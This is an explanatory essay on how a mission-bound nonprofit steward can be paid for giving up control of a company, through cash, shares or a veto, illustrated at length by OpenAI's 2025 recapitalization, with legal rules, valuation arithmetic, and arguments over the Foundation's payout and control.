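# Cash, Equity or a Veto: How a Safety-Focused Steward Should Be Paid for Control of a Technology

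## What a steward sells and how it can be paid

A steward is a body that controls a company or a technology on behalf of other people and is bound to a mission by law or its own charter. Examples include a charity that runs a hospital, a trust that owns a drug maker, and a public agency that holds the rights to a dangerous invention. Stewards sometimes give up control, often because the business needs more money than donors or taxpayers will put in. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a handbook chapter by two American assistant attorneys general, says roughly that nonprofit hospitals sell to for-profit buyers to get capital or to find the partners they think they need to survive.

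Whoever takes control of the technology owes the steward a payment. It can be cash, shares in the company, a veto (a right to block specified decisions without the power to run the company), or a mixture. OpenAI settled a similar question with its nonprofit parent in 2025.

### Control and the claim on profits

A company's owner normally has a claim on its profits and control over it, meaning the power to appoint and remove the directors and so to direct what the company does. An ordinary share carries a little of each, but lawyers can separate the two. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* gives the example of the clothing company Patagonia, where a trust holds the voting control and a separate nonprofit holds 98 percent of the rights to the company's cash, which it spends on environmental causes. The split was for tax reasons. Because the nonprofit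 does not manage the company, its income from the company counts as passive and goes untaxed.

Suppose a charity founded a company worth 100 units, and that it holds a right to 40 percent of the profits and the sole power to appoint directors. Investors and staff hold the other 60 percent. As a claim on profits, the charity's position is worth 40. A buyer who wanted to run the company would pay more than that, because the buyer would also get to choose the managers and the products. The extra amount is the control premium. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin put the usual premium at 20 to 40 percent, and Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofit law at UCLA, said she had heard 40 percent. At those rates, the charity's position would sell for between 48 and 56. Suppose the parties settle on 50.

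The rule of thumb fits best when a single buyer takes full control. In many deals, the charity's control is instead spread among many investors, none of whom ends up with a majority, so it is less clear who should pay the premium. Wiblin suggested imagining an auction in which rival companies and governments bid for the right to run the firm, but conceded that this may be the wrong test if nobody will hold that right afterwards. The investors still gain something, because the charity can no longer put its mission ahead of their returns.

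### Why a charity may not give either away

A nonprofit corporation may not issue stock, pay dividends or give its profits to the people who run it. It can pay them reasonable salaries, but it must use everything else for its purpose. Property held under this duty is a charitable asset, whoever manages it.

People often call the change of a nonprofit, or of its business, into a for-profit company a "conversion". The law professor Darryll Jones, writing in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024), thinks the word is misleading because a charity can never become anything else. It can only sell what it has, and the money it receives is then bound to charity just as the property was. On Jones's account, the trustees have duties toward the assets but no right to benefit from them, and the real owners are the taxpayers, who subsidized the charity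 through its tax exemptions. When a hospital sells itself and can no longer do its old work, American courts apply a doctrine called *cy pres*, from the French for "as near as possible", and the proceeds go to purposes close to the original ones, often through a new grant-making body called a conversion foundation.

The price has to be at least fair market value, which is what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither was forced. The bargaining should also be at arm's length, which is hard to arrange when the same people sit on both sides. Jones's remedy is to keep anyone who will own part of the buyer out of the seller's decision. Courts judge the process separately from the price. In *Smith v. Van Gorkum*, a Delaware case about an ordinary company, the shareholders received a premium for their stock, but the state's supreme court still found that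 the directors had breached their duties because the process was unfair.

A charity has no shareholders to object if it sells its assets too cheaply. In most American states, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, has standing to do so. The office inherited this role from England, where courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century and the attorney general gradually became their guardian. Carlson and Calder count at least 25 states that had specific rules for health care conversions by 2016. In California, a nonprofit must give the Attorney General's Office 20 days' notice before disposing of substantially all its assets. Maine is stricter, and under the Maine Legislature's *§194-G. Review criteria*, neither the attorney general nor a court may approve a conversion unless the charity will receive fair market value, backed by an appraisal, and has judged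 the sale to be the best alternative for carrying out its mission.

Eldar and Ørberg say state enforcement is often weak because it lacks money and staff. Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that "the law has a way of getting weak" when $150 billion is at stake.

Lawyers also disagree on what the fair price must cover. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that there is no legal duty to pay a charity for control separately from its share of the company's value. Chan Loui and Horwitz hold that the buyers must pay for everything of value that the charity loses, including control. In the invented company, they would disagree over the 10 between 40 and 50. The definition of fair market value seems to favor Chan Loui and Horwitz, since no informed seller would give up control for free if buyers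 would pay for it.

### The forms of payment

The charity can take cash or a promissory note, which is a written promise to pay a fixed sum by a fixed date, usually with interest. A note makes the charity a lender, so it gains nothing extra if the company thrives. If the company goes under, though, creditors get their money before shareholders get any.

Shares rise and fall in value with the company. They may or may not carry votes, and a minority of the voting shares gives the charity a voice without control. They may also come with a lock-up, a period in which the holder may not sell. A warrant is a right to receive or buy further shares if a stated condition is met. OpenAI's nonprofit has a right of this sort. The board's chair, Taylor, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit gains additional ownership once the company reaches a certain valuation.

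A veto gives the steward no money but lets it stop particular things, such as a sale to a foreign buyer or the release of a product that fails a safety test. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can veto the release of a model, while the nonprofit as a whole keeps control through its sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

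The table shows the outcome for the charity from the example, which gives up control for a price of 50, if the company triples in value to 300, stays at 100, or fails and leaves its shareholders nothing. The cash comes from outside buyers, so it does not reduce the company's funds. The shares carry no votes and amount to half the company, made up of the 40 percent the charity already had and another 10 percent for control.

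| What the charity holds | Company triples | Company stands still | Company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale: 40% of profits, and control | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Cash of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Promissory note for 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 to 50, depending on what creditors recover |
| Half the shares | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 in cash, 30 in shares | 110 | 50 | 20 |
| Warrant alone: a tenth of the company if its value reaches 200 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
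| Veto alone | 0, and the power to block | 0, and the power to block | 0, and little left to block |

These sums leave out interest, dividends and anything the charity might earn by investing its cash. They also assume that the company issues no new shares beyond those in the deal. This makes the shares look considerably better than they should, because a company that triples in value has often done so by selling stock to new investors, and each sale would shrink the charity's half. The warrant in the table is not a fair payment by itself. It is worth something on the day of the deal, but far less than 50, so a charity would take one in addition to other payment. A charity that needs money would also want other payment alongside a veto, though buyers will probably pay somewhat less for a company that someone else can stop.

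If the shares are under a lock-up, the 150 in the first column is a figure on paper, and the charity cannot make grants with it until the lock-up ends.

### Private foundations and public charities

How long an American steward can hold a large block of shares depends on its tax status. The tax code exempts charities under section 501(c)(3) and divides them into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation generally gets its money from one donor or a few, while a public charity draws on many small donors or belongs to a favored type, such as hospitals and universities. Congress distrusted private foundations and restricted them much more than public charities.

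Each year a private foundation must spend on charitable purposes about 5 percent of the market value of its assets, excluding those it uses directly in its charitable work, such as a museum building. Tax Notes prints the text of the rule, section 4942 of the tax code. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains that without a minimum, a foundation could take in gifts, invest them and never spend anything on charity. If the charity in the example were a private foundation with 50 in shares, it would have to spend 2.5 a year. If the company tripled in value, the charity would have to spend 7.5, even if the shares paid no dividend and it could not sell them.

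Private foundations also may not own much of any one business. The rule dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1969, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, says it was aimed at people who kept control of a company by moving their ownership into a foundation. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation may hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, counting the votes held by its insiders, such as its managers. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people have effective control of the company. Stock without votes is exempt as long as the insiders together stay under the same limit.

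According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation over the limit first pays a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess, and then 200 percent if it still has not sold the excess. If the charity in the example had taken its half of the company in voting shares, and no insider held any, its excess would be 30. The first tax would cost it 3 and the second 60, which is more than the whole payment.

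The limit has two narrow exceptions. The first, named after the food company Newman's Own, lets a foundation own a business outright if it holds all the votes and the business passes on all its net operating income. That rules out the outside investors who are usually the reason for selling. The second covers investments that a foundation makes mainly to advance its mission and only incidentally for income. Eldar and Ørberg report that the paperwork and the risk of penalties deter many foundations.

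The payout rule and the holdings limit do not generally apply to public charities, so a public charity can hold a controlling stake for decades and spend little of its value. OpenAI's nonprofit is in this position. Although it now calls itself the OpenAI Foundation, it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other grant makers are uneasy about a body of that size with no duty to pay out.

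### When control is itself the mission

Some charities own companies only for the income. Eldar and Ørberg classify the foundations behind IKEA and Rolex this way. In principle, a sale at full price doesn't harm the mission of such a charity, because it replaces one source of income with another. Britain's Wellcome Trust made this exchange when Glaxo bought its drug company in 1995, and it still had money to spend as a charity.

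Other charities own a company to decide how it behaves. Greyston Bakery, which a foundation owns, exists to employ people whom other employers turn away. A steward of a risky technology is in the same position, with more at stake. It can use its control to delay a product, pay for tests that no competitor pays for, or refuse a customer, none of which brings in income. Once it sells, it can use the money to fund research or campaign for regulation, but it no longer decides anything inside the company. Chan Loui said that OpenAI's nonprofit held "a position that is rare" and doubted that any sum could make up for losing it.

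Such a steward therefore has to consider both what the market would pay for control and what control is worth to its mission. In the example, the market might pay 10 for control of the company. If the charity judges that it would need 80 in grants to do as much good from outside, a sale at 50 meets the fair market value test but leaves the mission worse off. Maine's second condition, that the charity should have weighed the sale against its alternatives, addresses this problem.

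One weakness in the argument is that control on paper may not be control in fact. Eldar and Ørberg point out that a company that depends on outside investors' money will tend to follow their wishes, whoever appoints its board. Their example is OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then backed down. Eldar and Ørberg read this as a surrender to Microsoft, a minority investor. A steward in that position has less control to sell than its charter suggests, but it probably still has some. Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in 2024 secured the right to get it back with 9 percent interest if the company did not change its structure within two years. They would have had little reason to insist on this if the nonprofit's power were already worthless.

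## What OpenAI's nonprofit gave and received in 2025

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Co-founder Elon Musk put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Research soon cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. In 2025, the nonprofit swapped its claim on the subsidiary's profits for ordinary shares.

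### The capped-profit structure

The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and limited what investors could earn from it. Transformer gives the limit as 100 times the value of an investor's original holding. Any profit above that would go to the nonprofit, so it would be paid only after investors and staff.

Outsiders could only guess how much would go to those paid before the nonprofit, because OpenAI had not published each investor's cap. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit lawyer, told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft alone had invested more than $10 billion, so a 100-fold return would exceed $1 trillion. Her host, Rob Wiblin, had heard estimates of the total from $200 billion, from one person, to $1 trillion, from others. Later investors may have accepted lower caps.

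AGI also affected the nonprofit's claim, because Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached it. There was no agreed test for AGI. Chan Loui pointed out that Microsoft had every reason to deny that AGI had arrived, while the nonprofit would gain by announcing it.

### Why the old claim was hard to price

Wiblin explained the difficulty with an example. Suppose OpenAI has a 99 percent chance of making nothing and a 1 percent chance of making $100 trillion. The nonprofit's right to nearly all the profit above the caps would then be worth about $1 trillion today, more than six times the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in late 2024. If OpenAI were instead certain to make $200 billion, investors and staff would take nearly all of it, and the nonprofit's claim would be worth almost nothing.

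So the claim's value came from a small chance of enormous success, and small changes in the guesses about that success change the value a great deal. If the chance of $100 trillion is one in a thousand, the claim is worth about $100 billion. If the chance stays at 1 percent but the prize is $10 trillion and others take the first $1 trillion, it is worth $90 billion. An appraiser could not determine from the record of past companies which of these guesses is right.

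Chan Loui asked whether a claim that pays only after the first trillion dollars should count as nothing. She thought it shouldn't, because investors wouldn't have fought to remove a cap they never expected to reach. Their effort to remove it is good evidence that the claim had some value, though it doesn't show how much.

The figures discussed in late 2024 were much lower than Wiblin's trillion. Chan Loui had heard figures from $37 billion, as payment for the nonprofit's interest in the company's intellectual property, to about $80 billion, half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation. Neither figure estimates what the nonprofit's interest would be worth if OpenAI became extremely successful. The nonprofit was also in a poor position to argue for more. Chan Loui pointed out that it had $19 million in the bank, while the company was valued at $157 billion. She believed that Goldman Sachs was advising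 OpenAI as a whole in its talks with Microsoft, and she wanted the nonprofit to have its own valuation experts.

### The plan to end control

In December 2024 OpenAI's board announced that it was considering a new structure. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue profit while also working toward a stated public good. The nonprofit would give up control and hold shares, and independent financial advisers would set the number of shares at a fair valuation. The nonprofit would then run charitable programs in areas such as health care, education and science. To explain the change, the board wrote that investors were willing to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

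In terms of the earlier example, the steward would have sold control and its claim on profits together and been paid entirely in shares.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, when news of the plan first appeared. Musk had sued OpenAI that August for allegedly breaking an agreement to operate as a nonprofit, and he asked a federal court to block the change while the case went on.

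In February 2025 Musk went further and, with a group of investors, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's position. Chan Loui and Wiblin discussed the sum the next day in 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* describes the offer as an unsolicited bid for the nonprofit arm. The board unanimously rejected it within the week, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

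The $97.4 billion bid is the only cash price that anyone publicly offered for what the nonprofit had. It was 62 percent of OpenAI's latest valuation and higher than any figure Chan Loui had heard. But it is weak evidence of fair market value, because Musk owned a rival AI company, xAI, and might have offered extra to take over a competitor or bid mainly to raise the price for everyone else. A charity's board can also refuse a high offer if it believes the buyer would damage the mission. Still, after turning down that much from an outsider, the board would have had trouble defending a much smaller payment from OpenAI's own investors.

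### The May 2025 reversal

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Jennings's office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* says public pressure from Nobel Prize winners, former staff and community groups may also have contributed. Chan Loui liked the announcement but asked what would back it up, since OpenAI had not yet said what authority the nonprofit would have over safety.

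The reversal applied to the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to staff, Altman described a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" and said it was not a sale. He argued that the old structure made sense when one company might dominate AGI but makes less sense with many strong competitors. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* points out that ordinary companies don't cap what their shareholders earn, so the nonprofit was about to lose its right to the profits above the caps.

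Investors were meanwhile pressing for the change. In April SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest $40 billion, and *The OpenAI governance transition* notes that SoftBank made part of the sum conditional on a restructuring of this kind. In September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI had also reached a non-binding agreement with Microsoft.

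### The October 2025 terms

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, which exchanged old claims on the company for new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

The Foundation received shares then worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All shareholders own the same kind of stock, so if the company grows, they gain in proportion to their holdings, with no cap.

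The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6 percent a year. The higher the price is above that mark when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. The test is the share price, so money OpenAI raises by selling new stock does not count toward it. OpenAI has called the extra stake "significant" but has not published a number. It expects the warrant to help make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. Without the warrant, Microsoft's stake was slightly bigger than the Foundation's.

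**Control.** The Foundation keeps its power through a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from the 26 percent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what this stock does. It gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, along with the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

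- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create other stock that can vote for directors (with an exception for some acquisitions)
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

Although the Foundation has the sole right to appoint directors, Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by a group of critics of the restructuring, points out that others can fire them too. The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock if its board chooses to.

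**Safety.** A contract gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can demand precautions, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. Within nine months, this power faced what Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) calls its most significant test.

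**Directors.** The Foundation's board had eight members at closing, and seven of them, including Altman, also joined the board of the company, OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. One of the seven had to leave the company's board within a year. The people who appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors are therefore mostly those directors themselves. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of nonprofits, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The memorandum addresses this conflict of interest with annual training for the shared directors in the duties they owe to each board.

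**Services.** OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, models, research and intellectual property for free. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. No one has put a price on this right, which could be worth a lot to a charity that works on AI safety.

### What the states asked for

The states could have challenged the deal, but both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to largely overlapping conditions. Jennings's statement, printed in full in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, guarantees the appointment power, the identical missions, the safety committee and the access to technology. It also requires OpenAI to give her office advance notice of significant governance changes.

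Bonta's memorandum is more detailed about supervision. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California. He can hire experts to review any of these steps at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available four times a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. A California court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

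The memorandum is much thinner on price. Bonta's promise not to object relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, a looser test than Maine's requirement of fair market value with an appraisal. Jennings hired her own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, but her statement gives no valuation. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warn that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to hand over more shares, and complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Given Moelis's work, that complaint is too strong if they mean that no outsider examined the deal, but they are right that the public has no appraisal to check.

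### Was 26 percent enough?

OpenAI says the Foundation came out far richer. Taylor wrote that it was now one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever, that it still controlled the business, and that its shares would gain value as OpenAI grew. OpenAI also says the board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the deal possibly the largest theft in human history. He estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones. He reasoned that most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in futures where it makes more than $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit used to own most of the profit in those futures. He started from the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the profit caps totaled about $272 billion, a figure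 he considered too low.

The table compares the old claim with the new shares. It uses Levine's figure and Chan Loui's rough estimate of a trillion dollars for the amount others would have taken first. Profits are in today's money, and the sums leave out the warrant and any later sales of stock.

| OpenAI's total profits | Old claim, if others take the first $272 billion | Old claim, if others take the first $1 trillion | 26% of the shares |
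|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0 | 0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99.7 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The nonprofit's shares are worth more than its old claim if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if it does extremely well. The two are equal when total profits reach about 1.35 times the amount that others take first. That total is $370 billion using Levine's figure for the amount others take, and $1.35 trillion using Chan Loui's. In Wiblin's lottery, the old claim would have been worth about $990 billion and the shares $260 billion. The warrant would return some of the difference, but outsiders can't calculate how much without its terms.

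Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, which allows a rough check on the nonprofit's loss. If that was the average of what they expected OpenAI to earn, and others had a right to the first $272 billion, the nonprofit's claim was worth at least the remaining $228 billion. It was probably worth more, because the nonprofit would have collected all the surplus in good outcomes without covering the shortfall in bad ones. The shares it received were worth $130 billion, so this reasoning puts the loss at $98 billion or more. That doesn't establish a loss as large as Mowshowitz's $250 billion. If others had a right to the first $1 trillion, the same reasoning gives no minimum. The disagreement depends largely on how much others were entitled to before the nonprofit, a figure OpenAI never published.

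The other difficulty is that investors may have valued OpenAI at $500 billion only because they expected the caps to disappear. A capped OpenAI might have raised less money and fallen behind, and a quarter of a large company can be worth more than most of the profits of a failed one. SoftBank's conditions support this argument, as does the refund clause that investors obtained in 2024. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on existing ones. He also doubted that anyone who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would demand a refund when the company was valued at $500 billion.

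His reply seems right about the older investors, since the need for new money doesn't explain a gift to people who had already accepted a limit. One possible explanation is that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft gave up some rights over OpenAI in exchange. Mowshowitz noticed that Microsoft had held about 32.5 percent of the for-profit before the nonprofit got its shares. If the nonprofit's 26 percent had come from every holder in proportion to its stake, Microsoft would have ended with 24 percent instead of 27.

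The nonprofit probably gave up more in expected profits than it received in shares, though the size of the loss is very uncertain. It did better on control. Mowshowitz thought the control provisions were about as good as one could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a public benefit corporation, and that they would matter more than the money if they lasted.

### The Foundation's money since the deal

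The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion on December 31, more than Harvard or the Gates Foundation, according to its first tax filing after the deal. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) carries a long extract from the newspaper's report. The year-end total included $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. It has almost certainly risen since, because investors have valued OpenAI more highly in 2026.

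If the stake was still 26 percent at the end of the year, the stock figure implies that the company was worth about $540 billion. The rights were valued at almost a fifth as much as the stock, so whoever valued them thought the tenfold rise had a serious chance of happening.

Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's year-end wealth was cash. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports a total made up of both shares and share rights. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end wealth.

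Its promises are larger. At the closing, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical defenses against the risks of AI. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). OpenAI counts part of this toward the $25 billion and plans to spread the money over life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

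The payout rule for private foundations does not cover the Foundation, but it would require roughly $8 billion a year from a foundation of its size. Manheim's *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) argues that a charity whose leaders expect superhuman AI soon should plan to spend everything quickly, and that spending $25 billion within two years would prove they are doing their jobs. Manheim also notes that the $25 billion commitment came with no mention of planned share sales.

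That omission matters because the Foundation can't pay for grants on that scale with shares it keeps. At the year-end price, it would have to sell about 18 percent of its stock to raise $25 billion, which would cut its stake from 26 percent to a little over 21. The sale would not weaken its control because, as Aguilar and Bracy point out, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board through its Class N shares.

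The Foundation may soon find it easier to sell its shares. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Aguilar and Bracy, writing in July, mention a possible valuation of up to $1 trillion, which would make the Foundation's 26 percent worth up to $260 billion before any dilution from new shares. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, to make OpenAI warn buyers that a charity controls the company and must put its mission ahead of the share price. Large shareholders in a new listing usually agree not to sell for some months, known as a lock-up, so the Foundation might have to wait before selling on the market.

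### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case reached trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He sought $134 billion and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had carried no conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

On May 18 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, which included unjust enrichment. She said she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot and, according to Fortune (2026), suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Musk still announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*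 (2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI wronged its nonprofit or paid it too little. Bonta's office could still take up the matter. It confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI.

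## The cases for cash, for shares and for a veto

Hardly anyone in the argument over OpenAI thought its nonprofit should go unpaid, but people disagreed about what would do the most for its mission. Some wanted cash, or at least the right to sell shares quickly. OpenAI's board defended shares. Others thought the nonprofit should keep control, or at least have a strong veto, because they believed no payment could replace control.

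Rob Wiblin and Rose Chan Loui made many of the arguments for cash, shares and a veto in their 2024 conversation on 80,000 Hours, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. Neither settled on a single answer.

### Cash while it can still buy something

Wiblin argues for cash partly because shareholders in a young company often can't sell their shares, or can sell only a few at a time, until it lists on a stock market. He also didn't expect dividends, because he thought OpenAI would put its profits into more computing power for a very long time. A nonprofit that took only shares would therefore be rich on paper but have almost nothing to give away.

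Wiblin believed that the years before AGI were the crucial ones for funding safety research and work on how governments should handle the technology. By the time OpenAI was mature and profitable, he thought, AGI would probably already exist and there would be little room left to guide it. So many others would be spending money on the subject that the nonprofit's grants would be "a drop in the bucket". He concluded that taking only shares and locking them up for decades would "almost seem negligent", though he didn't know whether it would be negligent in law. Chan Loui compared it to getting a bequest and sitting around waiting for the other person to die.

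Wiblin also thought there were more ways to spend safety money than there had been five years earlier. Some technical research now needs so much hardware that it costs tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. Chan Loui added that a charity with cash could back a different AI company if it thought that company was more likely to build AGI safely. If the charity still held most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, it would be betting against its own investment.

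The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has a different reason for wanting the nonprofit out of shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the coalition, which had grown to more than 60 organizations by January 2026, planned to press the Foundation to diversify its assets in case the AI bubble bursts. Someone could think it unwise to keep $130 billion of charitable assets in one company whatever they believe about AGI.

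The usual reply is that fast-growing labs have little cash. Chan Loui was struck that OpenAI, despite its gigantic valuation, was so "cash strapped" that it had to keep raising money. The lowest figure she had heard for the nonprofit's compensation was more than five times what the latest funding round had raised. To pay it, OpenAI would have had to use money that investors had put in for research and computing. She suggested that the company might instead have to distribute some cash every year.

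Wiblin's fallback was to give the nonprofit the right to sell about 10 percent of its shares each year, which would cost the company nothing because the buyers would provide the money. This works only if there are buyers, which there were by 2026. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. The investment firm Thrive Capital was selling part of its large stake in OpenAI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*. OpenAI had also promised the nonprofit access to the company's "liquidity" in a letter to California's attorney general, quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

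So Wiblin's first premise is weaker than it was in 2024. At the end of 2025, a tenth of the Foundation's stock was worth $14 billion, about as much as the staff of both companies had sold. A sale that large might push the price down, but the Foundation could cover the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 by selling less than 1 percent of its stock. A lack of buyers no longer explains slow giving, unless the Foundation's shares carry restrictions that staff shares don't.

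The nonprofit could also borrow. Transformer reported in 2024 that the nonprofit might use its shares as collateral. A loan would bring in cash without a sale, but the nonprofit would still owe the money if the shares collapsed.

### Shares, and the argument for waiting

Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, argues that the nonprofit's stake will grow in value as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will spend this wealth on its philanthropic work. A cash payment would fix the public's share on the day of the deal, and everything the company earned beyond expectations would go to other people.

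This matters more at OpenAI than at most companies, because its leaders have long expected enormous gains. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its profit caps, in which the company said it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone. If the mission is for all of humanity to benefit from AGI, owning part of the company that builds it is a fairly direct way to carry out that mission. The same reasoning supports the nonprofit's old right to profits above the caps even more strongly than it supports a 26 percent stake.

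Taylor's board also denies that the nonprofit had to choose between shares and control. A month before the deal closed, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) described a nonprofit that would both control the company and share directly in its success.

Some people go further and think the Foundation should spend little for now. They point out that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. If OpenAI builds AGI and becomes extremely valuable, the Foundation is looking after something like humanity's endowment, and each dollar it spends today could have grown to a hundred.

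Rapid growth in the Foundation's stake is a weaker reason to delay giving than it seems, because the faster the stake grows, the more the Foundation can afford to spend now. If a $150 billion stake grew a hundredfold in six years, more than doubling each year, it would be worth $15 trillion. If the Foundation sold $20 billion of shares at the end of each year and spent the money, it would still finish with about $13.3 trillion, only 11 percent less. Nobody knows how to spend $15 trillion well, and the last trillion or two would probably do less good than $120 billion spent early.

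The choice is closer when growth is slower. The table compares three policies for a charity with a stake worth 100. The shares grow in value at a steady rate that would multiply them by ten in 15 years, roughly the growth at which OpenAI's warrant begins to pay. In the last column, they grow at that rate until the company fails in its fifth year and the shares become worthless. The charity immediately spends whatever it raises.

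| Policy | Spent after three years | After 15 years, with steady growth | Spent in total, if the company fails in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything at the start | 100 | 100 spent, nothing left | 100 |
| Sell a tenth of the holding at the end of each year | 37 | 250 spent, 206 left | 50 |
| Sell nothing for 15 years | 0 | Nothing spent, 1,000 left | 0 |

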